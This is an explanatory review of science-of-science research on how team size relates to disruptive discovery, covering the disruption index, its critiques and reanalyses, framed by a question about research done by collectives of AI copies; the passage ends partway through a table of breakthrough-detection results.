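# Team size, team composition and disruptive discovery: what publication data show and what they imply for collectives of AI copies

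## How do publication records measure a team and what it produces?

Researchers in the science of science use records of who signed a paper, what it cited, and who cited it later to study which kinds of team produce which kinds of work. A developer can run many instances of one trained AI model at the same time (AI copies), so AI copies could do research in enormous groups. Whether findings about human groups predict what such groups would produce depends a good deal on what the researchers counted as a team and as a result.

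### The databases

Most of the work uses one of three collections. One is Web of Science, a subscription database that in-house experts curate. *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2019) used 42 million of its articles, published between 1954 and 2014, and the 611 million citations among them. The data included only journal articles, so they missed much of the research in computer science and engineering, where people publish mostly in conference proceedings.

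OpenAlex is free and much larger. It draws on Crossref (a registry of DOIs, the permanent identifiers that publishers attach to papers), the medical index PubMed and preprint repositories. For older work, it also uses Microsoft Academic Graph, a catalogue that Microsoft closed at the end of 2021. The founding paper, *OpenAlex* (2022), reported about 209 million works. A later evaluation, *OpenAlex* (2025), counted 271.3 million in November 2025, plus an optional 192 million records with poorer metadata.

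SciSciNet is a cleaned-up version of the Microsoft catalogue for people who study science. Lin, Yin and colleagues (2023) built it from 270.7 million records. They dropped patents and anything with neither a document type nor a DOI, merged the preprint and conference versions of a paper into one entry, and set retracted papers aside. That left 134 million publications and 1.59 billion links from papers to their references. So a study that claims to cover all of science may use only about half of the raw records.

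### What an author list records

A paper's team size is the number of names on it. This count gives equal weight to someone who ran one assay and someone who spent three years on the project. It omits uncredited helpers and includes people listed as a courtesy.

Some evidence on who does what comes from LaTeX, a typesetting system in which authors can define their own shorthand commands. These habits differ from person to person, a little like handwriting. *Writing Patterns Reveal a Hidden Division of Labor in Scientific Teams* (2025) traced such commands through 1.6 million source files to estimate each author's share of the writing in 730,914 papers. An earlier paper on the same data, *Hidden Division of Labor in Scientific Teams* (2025), describes a split between authors who mainly write the introduction and discussion and authors who mainly write the methods and experiments. These estimates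 were checked against only 14 detailed editing records, with a rank correlation of 0.6, and writing is only part of the labour. Still, two papers with five authors each can come from quite differently organized groups, and the author list alone doesn't show the difference.

To separate the effect of a large team from the effect of who joins large teams, a study must follow individuals from team to team. This is also difficult, because databases record names and many people share a name. Wu and colleagues wrote an algorithm to sort papers by person and tested it against ORCID, a registry in which researchers identify their own papers. When the algorithm grouped papers together, it was right 78% of the time (precision), and it found 86% of a person's output (recall). On a set of Chinese scholars, recall fell to 65%. They note that the method favours authors in large teams, because shared coauthors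 help to distinguish people with the same name.

The word "team" also has different meanings outside papers. On a patent, it means the listed inventors. On GitHub, a website where programmers share code, Wu and colleagues counted people as core members only if they had made more edits than the project's average contributor. They treated copying another project's code as a citation. The resulting network contained 26,900 of the 16 million projects they had collected.

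### Why teams have grown

Teams have become larger and more common. In Web of Science records, the average science and engineering paper had 1.9 authors in 1955 and 3.5 in 2000. The share of social science papers written by teams rose from 17.5% to 51.5% over the same period. It rose even in mathematics, from 19% to 57%, so expensive equipment cannot be the whole explanation. In the arts and humanities, however, solo authors still wrote more than 90% of papers in 2000.

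The best-known explanation comes from the economist Benjamin Jones's *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’* (2008). People have to learn what is already known before they can add to it, and as knowledge accumulates, each generation has more to learn. They can respond by studying for longer or by mastering a smaller share of the field, but those who master a smaller share need collaborators to complete their work. Jones's example is the microprocessor. Ted Hoff had the idea and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither knew how to turn the architecture into a working chip. Federico Faggin knew how, and by one account he may have been the only person in the world who did.

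Jones tested the idea on US patents from 1975 to 1999:

- The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33, and the trend was upward in all 36 technological categories.
- Inventors' age at their first patent rose by about 0.66 years per decade. (The ages come from a subset of inventors whom Jones could match to public birth records, and he cautions that it is not a random sample.)
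- Solo inventors became less likely to switch fields between one patent and the next, by about 6% per decade.

He also compared fields, measuring how much knowledge an invention rested on by the size of the tree of earlier patents behind it. Fields with larger trees had larger teams and less switching. Drug patents averaged 2.91 inventors, while amusement device patents averaged 1.41.

Surprisingly, inventors in 31 of the 36 categories first patented at about 29, whether they worked on organic compounds or on furniture. Jones's model explains this by career choice. People avoid a field that demands extra years of study without extra reward, so the length of training evens out across fields, and inventors in deeper fields specialize more narrowly instead. A change in how people give credit would also lengthen the list of names on a patent, but it would not obviously keep solo inventors in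 one field. The field-switching result is therefore stronger evidence for Jones's case than the team sizes are.

Growth in team size may have slowed recently. Matsui (2026), in *Return of the solo author*, tracked the share of single-author papers in OpenAlex and found that its long decline flattened or reversed after late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. The change in slope was significant in 22 of 26 fields, but the new trend was upward in only 11. Among journals and other venues that the database covered continuously from 2018 to 2024, the decline slowed sharply but did not reverse. Matsui interprets this as researchers giving language models some of the work that coauthors used to do. He has no record of who used a model, so his evidence is the timing and the pattern across fields (strong in computer science and psychology, absent in physics and chemistry). Whatever the cause, the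 author list of a solo paper from these years does not show how much of the work a machine did.

### Impact, novelty and disruption

After counting a team's members, a researcher has to choose which outcome to measure. The literature uses three, which popular accounts often conflate, but SciSciNet's main table has separate columns for each.

*Citation impact* is the number of later papers that cite the paper under study, called the focal paper. Careful comparisons stay within one field and year, and a hit paper is usually one among the most cited 5%. In science and engineering, team papers received 1.7 times as many citations as solo papers in 1955 and 2.1 times as many in 2000. Wu and colleagues found that the share of self-citations rises with team size, from 2.9% of citations to single-author papers to 12.3% for three authors and around 30% for fifty or more. Removing self-citations shrinks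 the team advantage by only 5 to 10%.

Citation counts don't show how later researchers use a work. Funk and Owen-Smith (2017), in *A Dynamic Network Measure of Technological Change*, give an example from university patents. Federal research funding and commercial ties were both associated with more citations, so citation counts don't distinguish their effects. But federally funded campuses tended to produce inventions that drew attention away from earlier technology, while campuses with deeper commercial ties tended to produce inventions that reinforced it.

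*Novelty of combination* measures how unusual a paper's mix of sources is. The usual method is to check whether researchers cite each pair of journals in the reference list together more or less often than chance predicts. A pair cited together less often is an atypical combination. The score needs no later citations, so it is available on the day of publication, but it does not measure whether anyone found the combination useful. It also misses a new idea if the paper cites the usual journals.

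A paper is *disruptive* if later authors cite it and stop citing the work it built on, because it has then in some sense replaced that work. If they go on citing both, the paper has extended the earlier work.

### The disruption index

Funk and Owen-Smith devised the measure for US patents, which suit it well because applicants must list the earlier inventions relevant to their own and have reasons to do it properly. An irrelevant entry weakens the patent, and a missing one can invalidate it. Every later patent that cites the focal patent or any of its predecessors scores +1 if it cites the focal patent but none of its predecessors, −1 if it cites the focal patent and a predecessor, and 0 if it cites only predecessors. The index is the average of these scores. In one of their illustrations, six later patents score 0, −1, 1, 1, −1 and 1, so the index is 1/6, or 0.17.

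They called it the CD index, for consolidating and destabilizing. Wu and colleagues applied it to papers as the disruption index, D, and it is the measure behind their claim that small teams disrupt while large teams develop. In their form:

D = (i − j) / (i + j + k)

Here i is the number of later papers that cite the focal paper but none of its references, j is the number that cite the focal paper and at least one of its references, and k is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the focal paper. D ranges from −1 to +1. A paper with a positive score is called disruptive, and one with a negative score is called developmental. Both terms describe a pattern of citations, not the paper's quality.

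Suppose 6 later papers cite only the focal paper, 2 cite it along with its references, and 12 cite only its references. Then D = (6 − 2) / (6 + 2 + 12) = 4/20 = 0.20. The first row below shows this case, and the other rows change one thing at a time.

| Only the focal paper (i) | Both (j) | Only its references (k) | Citations to the focal paper | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 12 | 8 | 0.20 |
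| 2 | 6 | 12 | 8 | −0.20 |
| 6 | 2 | 0 | 8 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 2 | 392 | 8 | 0.01 |

The focal paper has eight citations in every row. Swapping i and j flips the sign of the score. The last two rows show how strongly the score depends on k, which does not count citations to the focal paper. A paper that cites a famous work will have a huge k, so its score will be near zero however later authors treat it.

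Wu and colleagues illustrate the two ends of the scale with two physics papers that have similar numbers of citations. The first, published in 1987 by Per Bak, Chao Tang and Kurt Wiesenfeld, introduced self-organized criticality, the idea that some systems drift by themselves into a state where a small disturbance can set off an avalanche of any size. Its D is 0.86, in the top 1% of papers. That means at least 86% of the later papers citing either it or its references cite it but not its references. The second, from 1995, reports Bose–Einstein condensation in a gas of sodium atoms. Einstein had predicted this state of matter in 1925 from work by Satyendra Nath Bose. People who cite the 1995 paper nearly always cite Bose and Einstein too, and its D is −0.58, in the bottom 3%. Wolfgang Ketterle shared the 2001 Nobel Prize in Physics for that work, so a low D doesn't mean a paper is unimportant.

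It is an unusual Nobel paper, though. The 877 prize-winning papers that Wu and colleagues scored averaged 0.10, which is in the top 2%, and they take this as evidence that D measures something real. They also asked 20 scholars to nominate disruptive and developmental papers in their own fields. The disruptive nominees averaged 0.215 and the developmental ones −0.011. This is encouraging, although the scholars had first seen the two physics papers as examples of what to look for.

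D gives a direction but no magnitude, so a paper with eight citations can outscore one with eight thousand. Funk and Owen-Smith therefore offered a second version weighted by citations. D also treats disruption and development as opposites. Bornmann, Ettl and Leibel, in *In search of innovative potential* (2024), point out that a paper with a great many citations of both kinds scores near the middle, as if it had done neither. They add that the score depends on honest citing, on how long one waits for citations and on what the database covers. Huang and Xie, in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (2026), argue that the length of reference lists distorts D enough to have produced the finding that small teams are more disruptive.

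Most papers have a D very close to zero. When Bornmann and colleagues scored 8,560 papers from *Nature* and *Science* with a stricter variant of the index, the highest value was 0.5, and only four papers reached 0.3. In Wu and colleagues' data, review articles average −0.0009 and the original research they review averages 0.0008. That gap of 0.0017, on a scale from −1 to 1, spans the 46th to the 77th percentile. Wu and colleagues report most of their team-size results in percentiles, so a steep fall on their charts can correspond to a very small change in D.

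## Do small teams disrupt and large teams develop?

The claim that small teams disrupt and large teams develop comes from Wu and colleagues, who computed the disruption index for papers, patents and software. Larger teams scored lower in all three. James Evans, a sociologist and the study's senior author, gave the detection of gravitational waves as an example of what he thinks large teams do. The paper reporting the detection had more than 1,000 authors, and the work led to the 2017 Nobel Prize in Physics. Evans told the news site The Conversation that it "could possibly have been the most conservative experiment in history", because it tested a hypothesis that Einstein had put forward alone a century earlier.

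### The main numbers

The abstract mentions more than 65 million works, but D could be computed for fewer than 27 million of them. A third of the papers had never been cited. The patent analysis was limited to citations that applicants had added, which the records identify only from 2002. Almost all the software projects dropped out.

| | Collected | Scored | Years scored | Fall in disruption percentile from 1 to 50 members |
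|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 42 million | 24,174,022 | 1954–2014 | 70 points |
| Patents | 5 million | 2,548,038 | 2002–2014 | 30 points |
| Software projects | 16 million | 26,900 | 2011–2014 | 50 points |

Teams of one to ten wrote 98% of the papers, so the differences within that range matter more than the results for teams of fifty in the last column, although those have attracted the most attention.

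Of single-author papers, 8.6% were among the most disruptive 5% of papers, compared with 1.4% of ten-author papers. A solo paper was therefore about six times as likely as a ten-author paper to be highly disruptive. If team size made no difference, both figures would be 5%. The solo figure was 1.72 times that, and the ten-author figure was 0.28 times.

Citations follow a different pattern from disruption. Solo authors were as likely as five-person teams to write a hit paper, and ten-person teams were 50% more likely. The gap in disruption between small and large teams is widest among hit papers, where small teams' work is the most disruptive of all and large teams' work is the most developmental. Disruption fell as team size grew in every period studied, and in 86% of the 10,907 journals when a separate line was fitted for each.

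The software result deserves less weight than the other two. In that network, 69% of the projects have a D of exactly 1, which makes it impossible to pick out a top 5%, so the result is based on a count of those projects instead. The network also has only about four links per project, so a single link can change a project's score a lot.

Huang and Xie reproduce the decline for papers but attribute it to large teams' longer reference lists. Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) reject that explanation in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*.

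### What the authors checked

Some of the checks test whether D measures disruption at all. They use the D scores of Nobel papers and review articles, and the survey in which 20 scholars nominated 190 papers as disruptive or developmental. Given a random nominee of each kind, D ranks the two correctly about 83% of the time.

Titles also differ between disruptive and developmental papers. Some titles name an earlier scientist whose work the paper cites, as "Bose–Einstein condensation" does, and the 148,303 papers with such titles have an average D in the bottom quarter. "Introduce" and "change" are more common in the titles of disruptive papers, and "confirm" and "endorse" in those of developmental ones. Less predictably, "tool", "device" and "technique" are also more common in disruptive papers' titles, and "theory", "model" and "hypothesis" in developmental ones. So a high D may often mark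 a useful new method, which later researchers can cite without citing the work it built on.

Nobel papers also offer some support for the team-size claim. The share of them that were both disruptive and written by three or fewer people was nearly three times the share among other papers from the same journals and period. But Huang and Xie compare prize papers with others from the same field and decade, and find that the prize papers have more authors.

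Another check tested whether disruption falls with team size because small teams write theory and large teams run experiments. It split 4,258 papers from a preprint server by whether they contained any figures, since empirical papers usually have more of them. This is a crude test, but disruption fell with team size in both groups. It also fell among review articles, which don't involve running experiments. Excluding self-citations, counting only well-cited references and leaving k out of the formula did not change the direction of the result.

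The patent result is more fragile because it depends on whose citations are counted. Patent examiners add their own citations, which Wu, Wang and Evans excluded on the ground that they point to competing technologies rather than the ones the inventor built on. Their 2017 preprint of the study, *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, reports that for patents from 2009, disruption falls as teams grow if applicants' citations are used, but rises if examiners' citations are used. The reason for preferring applicants' citations is sensible, but a reader who disagreed with it would come to the opposite conclusion about patents.

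### The same person in different teams

People who join large teams may differ from those who work alone or in pairs. The study tested this by comparing each researcher's work across teams of different sizes.

The preprint gives the clearest account, based on 88,863 people with Google Scholar profiles. In a first regression, which did not account for who wrote each paper, D was 0.00027 lower for each extra team member. A second regression subtracted each person's average D and average team size from the values for their papers, so that each person's papers were compared only with their own average. D was still 0.00018 lower per extra member. So about two-thirds of the original slope remained when the same people moved between teams, and the other third came from differences between people. Adding 100 variables that described the wording of each title and abstract reduced the within-person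 drop only slightly, to 0.00017.

These numbers are small. At 0.00018 per member, D would fall by about 0.0014 for a researcher who moved from a team of two to a team of ten. This drop is slightly smaller than the gap in D between review articles and the research they review, so it can still change a paper's percentile a good deal.

The published version repeats the comparison on Web of Science records, with controls for year and broad field, and the decline persists. Those records contain name-matching errors, so some of the "same person" comparisons are between different people with the same name. Google Scholar profiles are more reliable for identifying individuals, but they cover only people who set one up.

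The author control removes stable differences between people, such as talent or a taste for unfashionable problems, but not differences between projects, and researchers choose team size to suit the project. Someone might write up a speculative idea alone and, the same year, join thirty colleagues to measure a known quantity more precisely. The solo paper would probably be more disruptive even if team size had no effect. Wu and colleagues concede in the preprint that their controls may miss detailed differences between an author's projects. Yet in the published paper they write that the larger part of the difference "appears to emerge as a consequence of team size itself", which is more than these regressions can establish.

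Mirta Galesic, who studies social dynamics at the Santa Fe Institute, suggested to The Conversation that small and large teams may instead be working on ideas at different stages. A new idea begins with a few people, and if it survives their scrutiny, it attracts money and more researchers. This could also explain the within-person result, since a researcher can start one idea and join another at a later stage. Separating the two explanations would require cases in which something unrelated to the project determined the size of the team, and Wu and colleagues had none.

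### Older sources, later recognition

Wu and colleagues found that larger teams also tend to cite newer and more highly cited work than smaller teams do. Of single-author papers, 7.2% were among the 5% of papers with the oldest references on average, compared with 1.6% of ten-author papers. The average difference in reference age is modest. The curve they fitted to papers from 2010 implies that a ten-author paper's references are about 15% younger than a solo paper's.

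The preprint rejects the idea that large teams don't know the older literature, because with more members from more areas they should know at least as much of it as a small team does. If so, they know the older work but build on something else.

Small teams' preference for obscure references is not independent evidence that they are more original. Lingfei Wu, the first author, recalls in the essay *Small Teams Think Deep* that the disruption result led him to expect this preference. Few later papers cite an obscure reference, whether or not they also cite the focal paper, so j and k tend to be small and D tends to be high. The preference might therefore account for part of small teams' advantage in D, whether or not their ideas are newer.

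Recognition comes later for small teams. The 2019 paper measured this with the Sleeping Beauty index, which is high for papers that attract little notice for years and then a burst of citations. The average percentile on this index for teams of one or two was twice that for teams of ten. Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, say that small teams' transformative work takes a decade or more to become visible, and that larger teams can appear more disruptive if one counts only five years of citations. This is somewhat at odds with the 2019 paper, which reported that the decline in disruption with team size held for citation windows from 5 to 40 years.

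Many disruptive papers never gain recognition. They were more likely than developmental papers to be among the least cited 10%, at almost every team size and over every period. Developmental papers were more likely to reach the most cited 1% within 20 years, and disruptive papers overtook them only after more than 30 years. In the University of Chicago's *Bigger teams aren’t always better in science and tech*, Evans concludes that funders should support many small, largely unconnected efforts and expect most of them to fail.

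The paper also describes a "ripple effect", in which large teams eventually develop what small teams began. Among 2,640 papers by three or fewer authors that were both very highly cited and noticed very late, the share of citations from larger teams grew over time. Some of that growth would have happened anyway, because the share of all papers written by teams of three or fewer fell from 91% in 1954 to 37% in 2014.

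### Engineering and computer science

The decline held in about 90% of disciplines. The consistent exceptions were engineering and computer science, which are the fields closest to AI research.

The paper attributes the absence of a decline to the database's lack of conference papers. This is plausible, but the paper does not test it by adding conference papers. Fewer than 1% of the journal articles on artificial intelligence had more than six authors, so these data can't establish much about AI in either direction.

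Among the software projects, disruption fell with team size in each of the seven most popular programming languages. This doesn't fill the gap, because the software data have the weaknesses already described and building on someone's code is not the same as building on their research.

Liang, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research*, used conference papers from AI venues between 1995 and 2020. They found that the average D of papers from industry teams was 42% higher than that of papers from academic teams, though the absolute difference may be small. They also found that papers with more authors received more citations, after allowing for seniority, year and subfield. They had the data to compare small and large AI teams on disruption but report no such comparison.

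### Proposed causes

Wu and colleagues suggest that large teams are drawn to safe projects because they depend on a steady flow of funding. Funders reward success, so a failed project threatens both a team's income and its reputation.

The paper argues that small teams have less to lose and more to gain from an untested idea, citing Clayton Christensen's *The Innovator's Dilemma*, a book about companies. Evans told Physics World that small teams also have to look elsewhere because they can't compete with large ones at extending earlier work. John Walsh, who studies science and innovation, told The Conversation that a gamble by a small team also puts fewer careers at risk. He thought it unclear whether small teams start with more unusual ideas or just find it easier to change direction when something unexpected turns up.

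The remaining explanation is psychological. The paper cites earlier research in which people in large groups produced fewer ideas, remembered less of what they learned, dismissed outside opinions more often and tended to neutralize one another's views. Evans thinks a large group has to settle on what everyone can accept, and he says "the common denominator, when you have a lot of people, is yesterday's hits". Steve Kozlowski, an organizational psychologist, puts more emphasis on the difficulty of coordinating, which grows when members come from different disciplines and start from different assumptions.

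Wu and colleagues did not test any of these causes directly. They had no measure of how a team made decisions, how its members felt about risk or how badly it needed its next grant.

"Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology" compared 477,702 papers from 2004 to 2014 that acknowledged one of several large government funders with papers from the same journals that acknowledged none. The funded papers had an average disruption score (D) of −0.0024, in the bottom 31%. Small teams with this funding were as developmental as large ones. Among papers funded by the US National Science Foundation, disruptive work by small teams was about half as common as in the comparison group. The paper suggests that reviewers may be cautious, that applicants may write cautious proposals to please them, or that a team may feel bound to carry out the plan it submitted.

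This fits the idea that depending on a funder makes researchers conservative. It fits less well with the idea that smallness itself produces disruption, because these teams were small and did not disrupt. But agencies don't award grants at random, so the funded teams may have had more conventional projects to begin with. And Web of Science only began recording funding systematically in 2008, so some of the "unfunded" papers probably had grants.

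Disruption falls with each additional author, starting with the second, which is another reason to doubt that the pressures of a large organization fully explain the decline. A team of three seldom has a payroll to protect or many members' views to reconcile, yet its papers are already less disruptive on average than those of solo authors.

### New concepts

In a later study, *Small Teams Propel Fresh Ideas in Science and Technology*, Lin and Wu (2023) looked for the first appearance of each concept instead of using citations. A paper counted as introducing a concept if its title was the first in the data to contain a particular topic from a list that Microsoft had compiled for its academic catalogue of scientific work. A patent counted if it was the first to receive a particular code in the classification that patent offices use.

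The analysis covered 88 million papers published since 1800 and 6.6 million US patents filed since 1976. About 0.47% of the papers and 1.9% of the patents introduced something new by this definition. For patents, the probability fell as teams grew. For papers, it was highest with two authors and fell steadily with each increase in team size after that, whereas solo authors had scored highest on the disruption index.

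The correlations with team size were tiny, at −0.002 for papers and −0.03 for patents. Correlations with such rare events are usually small, so a pair and a team of ten could still differ by a worthwhile amount. The long time span is a bigger problem. Papers from the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries usually had one or two authors, and they had more chances to be first because most of the labels had not yet appeared in any title. Lin and Wu report no adjustment for publication year.

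## Is the small-team result an artifact of how disruption is measured?

The small-team result is partly an artifact of how disruption is measured. Critics of the result have good evidence that a paper's disruption score depends on the length of its reference list and not only on how later authors use the paper. The most careful estimates still show disruption falling as teams grow, but by too little to matter much in practice. In October 2026, Huang and Xie went further and claimed that large teams are more disruptive, but the evidence for that claim is much weaker.

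### How a reference list changes the score

Suppose the toy paper with a D of 0.20 (i = 6, j = 2, k = 12) had listed one more reference, to a widely cited work. One of the six papers counted in i also cites that work, so it moves to j. Another 20 papers cite the work but not the toy paper, so k rises from 12 to 32. D falls by three-quarters, to (5 − 3) / (5 + 3 + 32) = 2/40, or 0.05, even though the discovery and the eight papers that cite it are the same.

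The larger k alone would have halved the score to 0.10, and the move from i to j halved it again. The two effects can also oppose each other. A move from i to j always lowers D, but a larger k moves D towards zero, which raises the score of a developmental paper because its D is negative. With i = 2, j = 6 and k = 12, D is −0.20, and increasing k to 32 raises it to −0.10.

Huang and Xie plotted average D against the number of references for 47 million papers in OpenAlex. Average D falls steeply as reference lists get longer, turns negative at about 11 references, reaches its lowest point at about 30 and then stays close to zero. The total fall is 0.0165, about ten times the gap in D between review articles and the research they review.

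They then shuffled the citations, so that each paper kept almost exactly the same number of references and citations but the links between papers became random. A shuffled network contains no real disruption, yet D still fell as reference lists got longer, by 0.0141, or 85% of the fall in the real data. This shows that dilution can be strong, but not that 85% of the real decline is spurious, because shuffling also removes nearly every case in which a later paper cites both a paper and one of its references. In the shuffled networks D sinks towards zero from above and never turns negative, so the fall is similar in size but comes about in a different way.

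### Citation inflation and missing references

The number of citations in the literature grows by about 5% a year, because researchers publish more papers and each paper cites more work. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, give the example of *Nature*, where the average article had 7 references in 1970, 24 in 2000 and 51 in 2020. Because this inflation lowers disruption scores over time and teams grew over the same decades, a comparison that pools old and new papers could find higher scores for small teams even if team size had no effect. But Wu, Wang and Evans found that disruption declined with team size within each period they studied, which limits how much of the decline inflation can explain.

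Petersen and colleagues object in particular to comparing famous papers from different eras. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on DNA, which had two authors and cited 6 works, has a D of 0.96. The 2001 paper on the human genome, which had more than 200 authors and cited 452 works, has a D of −0.017.

Missing data cause a cruder error. If a database has lost a paper's reference list, it can't record later papers as citing those references, so j and k are both zero and D is i/i = 1. Petersen and colleagues summarize a critique by Holst and colleagues, which found that such records are surprisingly common and concentrated in the early years. The critique addressed the reported decline of disruption over time, but early papers also had small teams, so the same error could inflate small teams' scores. Later studies therefore set a minimum number of references. Huang and Xie require five, which excludes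 11% of otherwise eligible papers. Petersen and colleagues require ten, which would have excluded 25%.

To isolate the effect of reference-list length, Petersen and colleagues compared two formats of the journal *PNAS*. From 2011, authors could choose a longer, online-only format called PNAS Plus. The journal reviewed both formats alike, and their papers had similar team sizes and citation counts, but the long papers averaged 57 references and the others 41. Across 18,644 articles, the long papers' D scores were slightly closer to zero, and the difference in references accounted for the whole gap. The coefficient implies that doubling a reference list moves D about 0.0027 closer to zero, or 0.4 of a standard deviation. (The paper gives 0.6, which is the effect of multiplying the list by 2.7.) The result is good evidence of dilution, but because the test used the absolute value of D, it doesn't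 show that longer lists make papers look more developmental.

### A reversal at eight authors

Petersen and colleagues then repeated the team-size comparison on 7.8 million articles from 1,000 large journals, published between 1995 and 2015. They scored each paper relative to others from the same journal and year, and controlled for references and citations. D rose with team size from three authors upwards, and the estimated effect of team size went from negative to positive at about eight authors. The difference in D between papers with 2 authors and papers with 25 was only 0.09 of a standard deviation.

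The Petersen group had counted citations for only five years. Lin and colleagues made this their main objection in their 2025 reply, *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, because small teams tend to gain recognition later. They fitted one of the Petersen group's models to 1.9 million papers from six different years, which gave them citation windows of 1 to 25 years. The slope of disruption against team size was positive at five years and turned negative at about ten.

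Since each window came from a different year's papers, the papers themselves could have caused the change. Lin and colleagues therefore took 676,831 papers from 2005, compared their five-year and twenty-year scores, and found the same reversal. (Elsewhere in the reply they follow citations only to 2020, fifteen years after those papers appeared, so the longer window may be shorter than they state.)

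But the citation window can't be the whole explanation. In Huang and Xie's data, unadjusted D falls with team size at every window from 2 to 30 years. A short window seems to produce a large-team advantage only when combined with other choices.

### The same data, 320 ways

Leibel and Bornmann (2025), in *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics*, tried to find out which choices were responsible. A multiverse analysis runs every combination of defensible choices. They combined five versions of the index with four citation windows and four yes-or-no decisions: whether to control for citations, control for references, drop extreme papers, and compare each author's papers only with that author's other papers. This produced 320 regressions, all using data from the same 108,322 papers from 2000 to 2005.

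They could reproduce both results from these papers. The 2019 model gave a slope of −0.024 standard deviations per additional author, and the Petersen model gave +0.006. Of the 320 slopes, 222 were negative and statistically significant, and 38 were positive and significant. The choices moved the slope by these amounts on average:

| Change to the model | Shift in the slope (standard deviations per author) |
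|---|---|
| Compare each author's papers only with each other | −0.0075 |
| Control for citations | +0.0049 |
| Control for references | +0.0013 |
| Count all citations to 2023 instead of five years' worth | +0.0017 |
| Count a later paper in j only if it cites at least five of the references | +0.0077 |

Neither side's preferred explanation accounts for much of the difference between the 2019 and 2025 studies. Longer windows moved the slope slightly towards a large-team advantage, the opposite of what Lin and colleagues would predict, and controlling for references hardly moved it. The studies differ more because one compared papers by the same author and the other controlled for citations.

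Leibel and Bornmann then dropped the models they considered hard to defend, keeping only those that compared authors with themselves, controlled for citations and used a window of at least ten years. Of the 60 that remained, 58 had a negative and significant slope. The average slope was −0.0091 standard deviations per additional author, and the steepest was −0.0154.

At the average slope, a team of seven scores about 5% of a standard deviation lower than a team of two, and that range covers more than three-quarters of the papers. The gap between the median author and one at the 90th percentile is about six times as large, at 30% of a standard deviation. In raw units, the average slope is a drop in D of about 0.00012 per added author. The 2017 preprint by Wu and colleagues estimated a drop of 0.00018 when the same people moved between teams. Studies with quite different data and controls therefore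 roughly agree on the size of this tiny effect.

The sample is unusual because Leibel and Bornmann kept only papers whose references were all in Web of Science. About four-fifths of these papers are in biology or medicine. The author comparisons also count a paper once for each of its authors in the sample, which makes the results look more statistically certain than they are.

The control for citations is also debatable. Leibel and Bornmann treat citation counts as a confounder, meaning something that affects both team size and disruption. But a paper is cited only after its team has formed, so citations can't have affected the team's size, and controlling for them may remove part of the effect of team size on disruption.

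They left open whether to control for the number of references, and the choice depends on why that number varies. If larger teams cite more because more people want their own work mentioned, the extra references distort the score and a researcher should adjust for them. But someone with a new idea may have little to cite. Jorge Hirsch's 2005 paper proposing the h-index, now a standard measure of a scientist's output, had six references. If a short list results from novelty, adjusting for its length removes part of the effect the researcher wants to measure.

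### Making the lists equal

Huang and Xie chose to adjust for reference-list length, and in their first test they kept D and changed the data. They took solo papers' reference lists as the standard and randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until every team size had the same mix of short and long lists. D fell with team size before the deletions and rose with it afterwards, whether they counted citations for two years, for thirty years or without limit. The main version of this test used papers published before 1990, so that all the citation windows could cover the same papers.

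Deleting references reverses the toy example, since removing the widely cited reference raises D from 0.05 back to 0.20. The test deleted references only from papers with two or more authors, so it tended to raise only teams' scores. That is probably unfair, because a thinned list is unlikely to be equivalent to a naturally short one. An author with room for only ten references will keep the ten that matter most, and later authors are likely to cite those too. Cutting a list of thirty to ten at random gives each of those ten a two-in-three chance of being deleted. Huang and Xie acknowledge that deletion changes which references remain as well as how many, and they describe the test as a diagnostic that doesn't identify a cause.

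It is also less clear than it seems that larger teams cite more. When Huang and Xie fit a straight line to the averages within each decade, they find between 0.3 and 0.5 more references for each additional author. But the averages themselves, which they give in their supplement, follow a curve:

| Average number of references | 1 author | 2 authors | 4 authors | 7 authors | 10 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
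| 1980s | 24.7 | 21.9 | 20.1 | 21.6 | 22.3 |
| 2000s | 32.9 | 30.4 | 27.9 | 30.4 | 34.8 |
| 2010s | 35.8 | 35.4 | 34.7 | 37.8 | 43.1 |

Solo papers cite more works on average than papers by four people, so the average number of references can't explain why D falls as teams grow from one author to four. The better explanation is that solo papers are especially likely to have very short reference lists, where D is highest. If so, the artifact comes largely from short papers by one person. Some of these are editorials and comments rather than research, and others may be more like Hirsch's paper. This would also help to explain why controlling for references made so little difference in Leibel and Bornmann's analysis, which excluded every paper with fewer than ten references.

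### One reference at a time

Huang and Xie's second approach replaces D altogether. Their one-reference disruption index, 1D, applies the old formula to the focal paper and a single reference, repeats this for each reference and averages the results:

d = (i − j) / (i + j + k), and 1D = the average of d over all the references

Here i is the number of later papers that cite the focal paper but not this one reference, j is the number that cite both, and k is the number that cite the reference but not the focal paper. An additional reference now adds another score to the average instead of increasing a single k. To save computing time, Huang and Xie estimate the average from 30 random draws per paper.

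Average 1D rises from 0.19 for solo papers to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. The rise appears in all four broad domains of science and in every decade from the 1970s to the 2010s. Its size is uncertain because a caption in the supplement gives it as 0.019 instead of 0.06. Those figures are about 0.1 and 0.4 of the standard deviation of 1D across papers. The comparison also excludes uncited papers, which make up 39% of solo papers but only 14.5% of papers with ten or more authors.

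To check that 1D measures disruption, Huang and Xie tested how well it distinguishes recognized breakthroughs from ordinary papers. They report the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen breakthrough paper scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. They also tested the number of references as a predictor, in case 1D was just a proxy for it.

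| Collection of breakthroughs | Papers scored | AUC of D | AUC of 1D | AUC of reference count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing Award (computer science) | 38 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.31 |
| Nobel Prize | 468 | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.40 |
| Lasker Awards (biomedicine) | 99 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| Test of Time awards (computer science) | 276 | 0.55 | 0.94 | 0.52 |
| *Physical Review* milestones | 270 | 0.40 | 0.98 | 0.52 |
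| *Science* Breakthrough of the Year | 318 | 0.26 | 0.95 | 0.65 |

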